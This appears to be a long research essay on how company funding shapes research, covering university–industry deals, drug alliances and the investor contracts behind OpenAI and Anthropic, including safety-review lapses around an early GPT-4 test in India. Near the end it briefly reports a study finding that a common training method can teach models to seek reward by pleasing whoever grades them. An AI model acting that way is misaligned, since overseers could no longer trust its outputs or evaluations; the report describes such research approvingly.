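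The review is only weak evidence that Novartis left the department's choice of topics alone. Novartis was paying for basic plant genetics, which the department already studied, so there may have been little to redirect. By 2002 the scientists also knew that Syngenta would not renew, so they had less reason to please it. AANS Neurosurgeon's *Information Influence Innovation* describes a radio interview in which Busch himself said that subtle influences of industry funding are hard to detect. A professor might choose one question over another with the sponsor in mind and never mention it.

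### What scientists report

*University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) reported a survey of more than 1,200 academics at 40 American universities. Biotechnology researchers with company support published and patented more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to say that their research had led to trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects.

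A similar survey of life scientists in the 1990s found that 14.5% of those with company support had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without it. It also found that 35% of the supported scientists had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing topics, compared with 14% of the others.

This second gap could exist even if company funding had no effect on whether scientists consider commercial value. For example, if 14 of 70 scientists already consider it, and companies fund 7 of those 14 but only 13 of the other 56, then 7 of the 20 funded scientists (35%) and 7 of the 50 unfunded ones (14%) will say they consider it. These percentages exactly match the survey's, but in this example the gap comes entirely from the companies' choice of whom to fund.

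A 2006 survey again linked company funding to trade secrets and to publication delays of more than six months. But patenting and trade secrecy had more than doubled since 1985 among scientists without company funding (Medical Xpress, 2009). By 2006, 43% of these scientists had applied for patents, up from 35% in 1995, while the share among company-funded scientists stayed at about 57% (American Medical News, 2009). Universities had been encouraging all their scientists to patent since the Bayh-Dole Act, so some of what looked like sponsors' influence in the 1980s may have been an early sign of a wider change.

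### When public money falls

One way around the selection problem is to study scientists who lost public money for reasons unrelated to their work. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had relied on those programmes with about 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut.

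Many of these cuts came from congressional budget decisions that had little to do with the science. The two groups had been similar beforehand. Private-sector inventors working on the same technologies did not patent more after the cuts, so a sudden commercial opportunity in those fields probably wasn't the cause.

| Outcome for the affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
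| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that usually receive some | +29% |
| Basic research papers | −26% |
| Applied research papers | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Patents that belonged to a private company | More than tripled |

These estimates imply that basic papers fell both in number and as a share of the total, from about 34% to 28%. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, and later inventors cited them less.

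Part of the loss may come from having less money. If a 14% cut in funding reduced every kind of paper by 14%, it would account for about half of the 26% fall in basic papers. The private share of the researchers' funding rose by only three percentage points on average, which seems small next to that fall. An earlier episode suggests that losing public money can have similar effects by itself. By the mid-1970s, the US military had cut its university funding by nearly two-thirds, and *Retreating from Science* finds that research output fell while some of the affected scientists became more likely to patent.

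But a shortage of money would not explain why the researchers in the later study patented more. Babina and colleagues think they did so mainly because companies claim the results of the research they pay for, while federal agencies usually don't. In one contract they examined, a company owned all the results of a project at New York University's medical school and could keep them confidential. The university could use them only for its own research and teaching. More than 40% of the company-owned patents in the study belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

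The number of researchers who founded or joined new high-tech companies fell by about 80%. This fall is easier to explain if the sponsor owned the idea and the researcher was not free to build a business on it. If private money had mainly pushed people towards applied work, the number should have risen, because a new company needs a practical idea.

The study's category of private funding also includes some money from non-profits, which may claim no rights. Howard Hughes funding, which is also private, seems to have encouraged scientists to explore new topics. The effect of company money alone could therefore be larger than the study suggests.

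### When a company joins the research

Working with a company can also leave academics more time for science. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis, 2019) compares teams that made the same discovery at about the same time, some with company scientists and some without. Because the discovery was the same, neither group started with a more promising or more commercial result.

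The academics who had worked with a company later published more about the discovery than those who had not. Bikard and colleagues attribute this to a division of labour in which the company's scientists took on the commercial development, so the academics could concentrate on the scientific questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also identified dividing tasks between people as a way to protect work that is hard to measure.

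However, these companies collaborated on the research and had their own scientists, whereas a sponsor with first claim on a department's results may contribute only money. The comparison also begins after the discovery, so it can't show whether the company influenced the choice of research question.

### Secrecy, topics and selection

The evidence is strongest for secrecy and ownership. Surveys twenty years apart linked company money to trade secrets, and contracts let sponsors demand them. Selection is unlikely to explain a delay that a contract requires. But a company doesn't always use its power, as the Berkeley students found, and contracts differ widely in their terms on publication and licensing.

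There is less evidence that companies change what scientists choose to study. The gap in the surveys could come entirely from selection. Babina and colleagues largely avoid that problem and still find a shift away from basic research, but they can't fully separate the effect of private money from that of having less money. Their estimate for applied papers is also imprecise, so applied papers could have fallen nearly as much as basic ones.

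Company ties do not generally make academics publish less. In the surveys, scientists with company support published more, perhaps because companies choose productive people. But the academics in Bikard and colleagues' study also published more, and its comparison removes much of that selection effect.

Heavy dependence on companies may be an exception. In the 1990s survey, scientists who got more than two-thirds of their research money from companies were less productive than those who got a smaller share, and their papers were less influential than those of scientists with no company money. Some of these heavily funded scientists may have turned to companies because they could not win public grants. Novartis supplied less than a third of the budget of the department it funded, and the broadest claim on record, in Sandoz's first contract with Scripps, never took effect. So researchers know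 least about labs that depend on a single company with rights to nearly everything the labs discover.

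## What rights do investors hold over AI labs, and how do they compare with drug alliances?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depended for several years on Microsoft, which had rights to nearly everything it developed. Microsoft supplied its computing power, invested $13 billion in it and held an exclusive licence to its technology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends on several companies. Much of the public information about these deals comes from company statements, court testimony and the FTC's 2025 staff report. Anthropic also published some of its contracts, with large parts blacked out, when it applied to list its shares in October 2026.

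### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began as a non-profit lab and sold commercialization rights because it needed computing power. In July 2019, when it announced the first of Microsoft's three investments, it said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI presented the sale of rights as a way to protect its research from commercial work, while critics of such deals expect the opposite effect.

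The 2019 plan covered only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later agreements changed most of the terms:

| Agreement | Exclusivity | Duration | Payments to Microsoft | Research methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | "Preferred partner" for sales, exclusive cloud provider | Until AGI | Not announced | No separate terms announced |
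| 2020 | Exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 | Not announced | Not announced | No separate terms announced |
| January 2023 | Exclusive licence, exclusive cloud provider | Until AGI | Profit share, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and reportedly a revenue share | No separate terms announced |
| October 2025 | Exclusive until AGI | Models and products through 2032 | Revenue share until a panel verifies AGI | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
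| April 2026 | Non-exclusive | Models and products through 2032 | Revenue share through 2030, up to a cap | Not mentioned |

The exclusive licence shut out other companies, but OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, according to Piedmont Exedra. Gilead's licence was stricter, since Galapagos could not sell a licensed drug in Gilead's territory.

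Nadella also explained why Microsoft wanted the technology as well as a financial return. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so OpenAI received computing power that Microsoft's researchers could otherwise have used. He called this "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", GeekWire reports. In a 2022 email he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft also had a financial motive, as a January 2023 memo to its board projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion.

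In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company and announced new terms with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could now buy computing power elsewhere without giving Microsoft the first chance to supply it, and could develop some products with other companies. Products it sold through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model, still had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

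Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could sell all its products through any cloud, though they would normally launch first on Azure. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, until the payments reached a cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts that cap at $38 billion.

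The change partly reflected what OpenAI was already doing. The technology journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) writes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Google's and Amazon's clouds, and that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. As recently as February, OpenAI and Microsoft had said jointly that the licence was still exclusive.

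This history resembles the pattern in biotechnology, where firms that were short of money gave up more control and tried to recover it later. Nadella said nobody else was willing to fund the early OpenAI, and by 2026 Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it. But OpenAI also gave Microsoft a lot in return for its freedom. In October 2025 Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI, a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and an end to the cap on its investment returns. Microsoft also had reasons to loosen the arrangement. It had started working with Anthropic, and one analyst told Foley that the April change should ease regulators' worries about lock-in.

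### What happened to the rights to research methods?

The October 2025 terms were the first public terms to treat research separately. They defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included in that category models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to this material were due to end by 2030, two years before its rights to models and products.

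It is not entirely clear whether Microsoft will see the weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) of OpenAI's research models. Fortune (2025) reported that it would not, but OpenAI's statement lists research-only models as research IP and leaves weights out of that category.

When OpenAI described its new deal with Microsoft in April 2026, it did not mention research methods. It called the deal an amendment, so the October terms may still apply, which would give Microsoft access to them until 2030 at the latest. But the companies could also have changed or dropped those terms without announcing it.

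Rights to methods could affect research differently from rights to products. Suppose OpenAI finds a cheaper way to train models. If Microsoft can use the same method for its own models, OpenAI gains less than it would by keeping the method secret. OpenAI then has slightly less reason to look for such methods and slightly more reason to work on things outside the licence, such as consumer hardware, which has been excluded since October 2025. However, OpenAI may have asked for that exclusion because it already planned to make hardware.

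### Microsoft's position inside the lab

Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees at OpenAI. In future it would be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees, or 500 at a lab of 5,000.

Embedded staff could give a partner the kind of information that Ciba-Geigy struggled to get from ALZA. One company in the FTC study described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. However, the right to place staff in a lab does not let a partner tell the lab's scientists what to study.

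Microsoft also obtained the right to take part in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected the sale of its technology, which is a weaker right than a veto. The testimony did not establish which decisions this covered. It could be little more than launch dates and prices, or it could include research, since moving computing power from a new product to a long-term project affects what there is to sell.

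Some of Microsoft's influence did not depend on a contractual right. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds of whom said they would leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Altman and others at OpenAI then asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about possible new directors. He objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and a candidate he had suggested later joined the board. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, but it had good reason to listen because all of OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft.

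### What the FTC found

FTC staff drew on the companies' internal documents up to September 2024. To protect confidential information, they usually did not say which partnership contained a particular term.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that the companies used these rights to different degrees, and that some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others.

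Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Drug companies also learn from their partners' research, but these cloud companies were learning to build a competitor to the lab's main product.

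One partnership had a parity term, which required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud comparable to those it sold directly. The lab could not release a new model on its own before it was available on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering a much better model there. The term mainly affects when and where a lab sells a model, though preparing every release for a partner's cloud also leaves engineers less time for other work.

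The labs also promised to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. FTC staff call this circular spending, and it limits what the partner can lose. One cloud company reasoned that it could rent the equipment to other customers or use it itself if the lab ran out of money. Because a drug company cannot resell a failed clinical trial, a cloud company has less need than a drug company to supervise how its partner uses the money, at least to avoid a loss.

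### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested large sums in Anthropic but got little formal say in how it is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

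*Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026 and could supply another $15 billion under a financing agreement. Google agreed to provide up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the funding milestones in contracts that Anthropic filed. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they are demanding. Amazon also agreed to limit its stake to 12%.

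Anthropic has committed to pay its partners far more than they have invested. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for the cloud capacity as the companies deliver it, even if the capacity goes unused. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate, it would need about eight and a half years of revenue to cover the $276.2 billion, leaving nothing for other costs. However, the payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic expects to grow.

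Another supplier, the chip company Broadcom, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic left $1 billion of the notes unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, so neither has the kind of exclusive right that Microsoft had over OpenAI. When Amazon announced a planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, it became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. This exclusive right covers one product, so it is more like a typical drug licence than Microsoft's broad rights were. OpenAI in turn planned to use a large amount of capacity on Amazon's own chips.

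### Drug and AI contracts compared

Economists have studied hundreds of drug contracts. Much less information is public about the AI deals, but it is enough to show some large differences between the two.

| | Drug alliances | AI partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| What the rights cover | Usually particular drugs, often limited by territory or use | Nearly all of OpenAI's models and products, for Microsoft |
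| Who sells the results | Usually the partner | Both the lab and its partners |
| Payments from sales | The partner pays the lab a royalty | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue |
| What staged payments reward | Trials, approval and sales | Revenue (Google and Anthropic) or computing capacity (Amazon and Anthropic) |
| Say over research | Often a joint committee; about one partner in eight could end particular projects | Consultation rights in at least one partnership; Microsoft has a part in "major decisions" affecting sales |
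| Shelving | The partner could shelve a project in 93% of contracts | The lab can still sell a model that its partner ignores |
| What the lab needs most | Money, and skill in running trials and selling drugs | Computing power and money |
| Approval before sale | A regulator must approve the drug | None for general-purpose models in the United States |

### Milestones without a regulator

A drug company and its partner can make a payment depend on regulatory approval, which neither of them controls. No outside body makes a comparable decision about AI models, so AI companies have to tie payments to another measure.

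Revenue milestones are easy to verify, but they reward sales regardless of how the lab made them. Suppose a lab needs another $1 billion in sales by the end of the year to receive $10 billion from an investor. It could reach the target by launching a new model in November, but its safety researchers want eight more weeks for testing. The lab would receive the investor's money if it launched early, whereas a drug firm that skipped a required trial would lose its approval milestone. Drug contracts include sales milestones too, but a drug can reach them only after a regulator has approved it.

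The pressure to launch depends on how easily the lab could raise the money elsewhere. The lab must issue shares or take on debt in return for a $10 billion investment, so missing the target costs it only the added expense of replacing that money. If another lender would supply the same amount at an interest rate two percentage points higher, that expense would be $200 million a year. A lab with no other source of money might have to launch. Fortune reported Anthropic's most recent private valuation as $965 billion, so the company probably has alternatives for now.

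Amazon's funding of Anthropic depends on computing capacity. This condition should have less effect on what the lab studies, since researchers can use the same chips to train a product or test a model's safety, although the lab still has to pay for the capacity.

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI, which is closer to the drug industry's use of an outside judge. In 2026 they removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments.

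### One model instead of many drugs

A biotechnology firm can license one molecule to a partner and keep another for itself. An AI lab, by contrast, puts much of its research into a few general models, and a method that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at medicine. Rights to the model therefore cover work in many fields.

This breadth gives a cloud company less reason than a drug company to steer a lab towards one scientific field. A drug partner that sells only cancer treatments has little use for a lab's discoveries about arthritis, but a cloud company can sell a better model to customers in almost any industry.

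The breadth also makes it harder for a lab to keep part of its research outside the deal. Galapagos could seek to exempt separate programmes from Gilead's option, but a lab with one main model has fewer separate programmes to exempt. OpenAI's 2025 contract instead divided the rights by type of knowledge, and set different end dates for rights to methods and rights to products.

### A lab with its own customers

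Unlike most research firms in drug alliances, OpenAI sells its products itself and pays its partner, Microsoft, a share of the revenue. It would therefore have strong reasons to develop products even if Microsoft had no rights. This makes it harder to tell whether Microsoft is steering OpenAI's research, because a shift towards products could also come from OpenAI's own interest in sales.

A revenue share could even shift effort away from products. In the earlier example, a lab split its effort 80 to 20 between product work and basic or safety work when the rewards were 2 and 1. If a partner took 20% of the lab's product revenue, the reward for product work would fall to 1.6 and the split would be about 72 to 28. OpenAI and Microsoft have not announced their percentage. If it were 20%, payments would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue, and the reward for product work would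 then return to its earlier level.

This effect could reverse if the lab has large fixed bills. A lab that pays out 20% of its revenue has to earn $10 billion to have $8 billion left for computing, so it may put more effort into products to make up the difference. Anthropic's minimum commitments create this kind of pressure without any revenue share.

Labs that sell their own products can still depend on partners to reach customers. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company could hurt Anthropic's sales by promoting another lab's models, without using any contractual right over Anthropic's research.

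### A supplier that is also a competitor

A drug company that dislikes a project can stop paying for it, but the research firm usually owns its laboratory. An AI lab may rent its most important equipment, its computing hardware, from its partner. If the partner limits access, the lab has to decide which research to cut, and it may protect the work that brings in money. OpenAI's later deals with Google and Amazon reduced this risk by letting it move some of its work to their data centers.

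Selling computing power to a lab also changes the partner's incentives. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Unlike a partner that earns only from products, a partner that sells computing power earns money when the lab runs a large basic research project. But a popular product uses computing power every day and helps the lab pay its bills, so in the long run a cloud company still has reason to prefer products.

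*Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft now develops advanced models of its own. A drug company with a competing product may shelve its partner's drug, but Microsoft cannot keep OpenAI's models off the market in this way. The greater risk for the lab is that its partner uses what it learns from the lab to catch up. Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Aghion's model suggests that a lab in this position may become reluctant to tell its partner about early discoveries. Embedded staff make such discoveries harder to withhold, which gives the lab a reason to keep the research that leads to them small or not to start it.

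### Safety testing that the law requires

A drug partner can't sell a drug until someone has paid for safety trials, so it can't profit by cutting them, though it may dislike the cost and delay. An AI lab and its partner have more choice about how much testing to do. They still have commercial reasons to test, since business customers avoid unreliable products and a serious accident could lead to lawsuits. Those reasons are weaker for research into problems that customers wouldn't notice.

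OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies have not explained what the guardrails are or who pays for them.

The law requires drug companies to do a minimum amount of safety testing, so even if partners had no effect on safety work in drug alliances, a partner might still affect it at an AI lab. Drug regulators do not require basic research, so the evidence from drug alliances is a better guide to how a partner might affect an AI lab's basic research than its safety research.

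## Did Microsoft's rights change what OpenAI researched?

OpenAI moved from research towards products during the years when Microsoft held its broadest rights, but there is little evidence that those rights caused the move. Microsoft was directly involved in only a few of the events critics cite. In the others, OpenAI's managers made the decisions, and they had several reasons besides Microsoft to put products first.

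### The GPT-4 test in India

The clearest case of Microsoft bypassing a safeguard involved a release rather than a research project. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had used them to review OpenAI's GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft ran an early version of GPT-4 in Bing for some users in India in 2022, before any such review (Roose, 2024). He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

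Microsoft at first said that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run a "small flight" that mixed in results from the early model, and that approval came only afterwards. Its spokesman had also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed the first GPT-4 release in early 2023, so the board may have been less formal in 2022 than it later became.

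In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises its findings about a GPT-4 test in India. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

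The same summary says that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the Bing chatbot's launch in February 2023 that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and Microsoft launched it anyway.

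In both cases, the partner was in more of a hurry than the lab. But bypassing a release check is different from changing what a lab studies, and OpenAI had already built the model that Microsoft tested. The India test could have affected research indirectly, since people have less reason to look for a model's faults if their findings won't delay a launch. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI dropped a project for that reason.

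OpenAI may also have skipped reviews without Microsoft's involvement. According to Futurism, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said in a 2026 deposition that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board.

### What Microsoft wanted from the research

Microsoft was interested in OpenAI's research before it had any rights to that research. In January 2018, when Microsoft was giving OpenAI a discount on cloud services, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella wrote to his executives, "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing". He wondered how the work could help Microsoft get ahead if OpenAI shared it. Channels TV's *Microsoft Boss To Testify On His Role In OpenAI’s Founding* (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies.

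The email shows that Nadella judged the research by its use to Microsoft, but not that he wanted to redirect it. Microsoft's later contracts addressed the problem he described by giving Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology and the right to place staff at OpenAI. Press coverage of the trial does not appear to include any message in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to start or stop a line of research.

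McCauley's testimony also suggests that Microsoft was not the source of the problems she saw. She said that when she joined the board in 2018, OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reports. By 2023 she doubted that the non-profit's board was really overseeing the company's for-profit arm, but the problems she listed were Altman's resistance to oversight, concerns about his honesty and complaints from senior staff. In a report prepared for the board, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, likewise blamed Altman for an environment "not conducive" to developing AI safely.

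### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

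*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller part of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra processors between reviews, but managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

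The promise was vague enough to allow very different budgets. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it at the end. If OpenAI had 100,000 processors in July 2023, the team could have expected 20,000 in the first year, or 5,000, or as few as 1,000. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. For example, 20,000 processors would have been 5% of the total if OpenAI had grown to 400,000.

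Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's executives refused the requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, so it influenced how much there was to divide, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft decided who got it.

Microsoft's rights may still have contributed indirectly. Five of the sources said the shortage became worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work at OpenAI, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power.

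Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back, and it was credible partly because Microsoft already had rights to the technology they worked on. Piedmont Exedra reports that Sutskever testified he changed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Microsoft's rights could therefore have weakened safety research without anyone at Microsoft intending it.

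But each step in this explanation is uncertain. Another of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Many employees might have threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal even if Microsoft had offered them nothing.

When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of change, because testing a new system helps OpenAI release it, while work on distant risks does little for current products. But OpenAI would have had this incentive without a partner, and Altman and Brockman may simply have thought that testing teaches researchers more.

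### The move towards ChatGPT

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified for Musk in May 2026 that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. She left after OpenAI closed her team in late 2024, because she saw no other job there that would let her do the same work.

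Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need large amounts of computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. But she said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony is first-hand evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed, but she was not in a position to say how much Microsoft influenced the change.

Ten current and former employees gave a more detailed account to the *Financial Times* for a February 2026 report, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora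 and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI had closed other projects unrelated to language models.

Three people who left over this shift had quite different complaints:

- Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power.
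- Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had the job of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her exit said she had found the task "impossible". She joined Anthropic.
- Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial economic research to work that promoted the company.

Tworek said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* took this as a criticism of Altman's focus on products and revenue. But people who knew about the dispute said that OpenAI's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language models were more promising. Researchers at a lab with no commercial partner could have had the same disagreement.

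None of the ten employees is reported to have blamed Microsoft. ChatGPT is also not the product Microsoft would most obviously have favoured, because it competes with Microsoft's own chatbot, although Microsoft earns money from it through its share of OpenAI's revenue and its sales of computing power. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Microsoft steered OpenAI's research, since Microsoft can use a better language model in its own products too.

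OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. He and the employees could both be right. If long-term research had fallen from 80% of OpenAI's computing power to 55%, it would still be the majority. If OpenAI's total computing power had also doubled, the amount used for long-term research would have grown by more than a third. Much also depends on whether Chen counts research on language models as long-term.

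### The departures of 2026

Other senior staff left during the spring and summer. Fortune (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, the vice-president in charge of OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, announced their departures in April. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

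OpenAI also reorganised its safety work. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that Heidecke's teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the company's head of alignment. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

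Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* links the wider group of departures to OpenAI's plan to list its shares. One Axios source called them a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Brockman publicly described them as a change in corporate focus.

Departures are a poor measure of what a lab researches, because a safety team's work can continue after its head leaves, and a company can change what its researchers study without losing any of them. For example, when OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, it moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. They may have continued some of their old work there.

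### Competition and OpenAI's own sales

The employees who described the move towards ChatGPT attributed it to competition. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. One former employee said OpenAI could not slow down without its competitors pulling ahead.

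OpenAI also had to persuade investors, including Microsoft, that it would earn enough to justify a valuation of $500 billion. But as a shareholder, Microsoft would have wanted the shares to rise in value even without any right to sell OpenAI's technology. OpenAI sells its products itself, so it would have wanted better ones in any case.

OpenAI still does research that is hard to sell. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In July, a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026). The team found that a common training method can teach models to please whoever grades them.

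The Apollo study is the better evidence, because a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to publicise such a flaw but could use a famous proof to advertise the model that found it. Neither publication shows how much of OpenAI's computing power goes to such work, or how much would have without Microsoft.

### How the companies and the court responded

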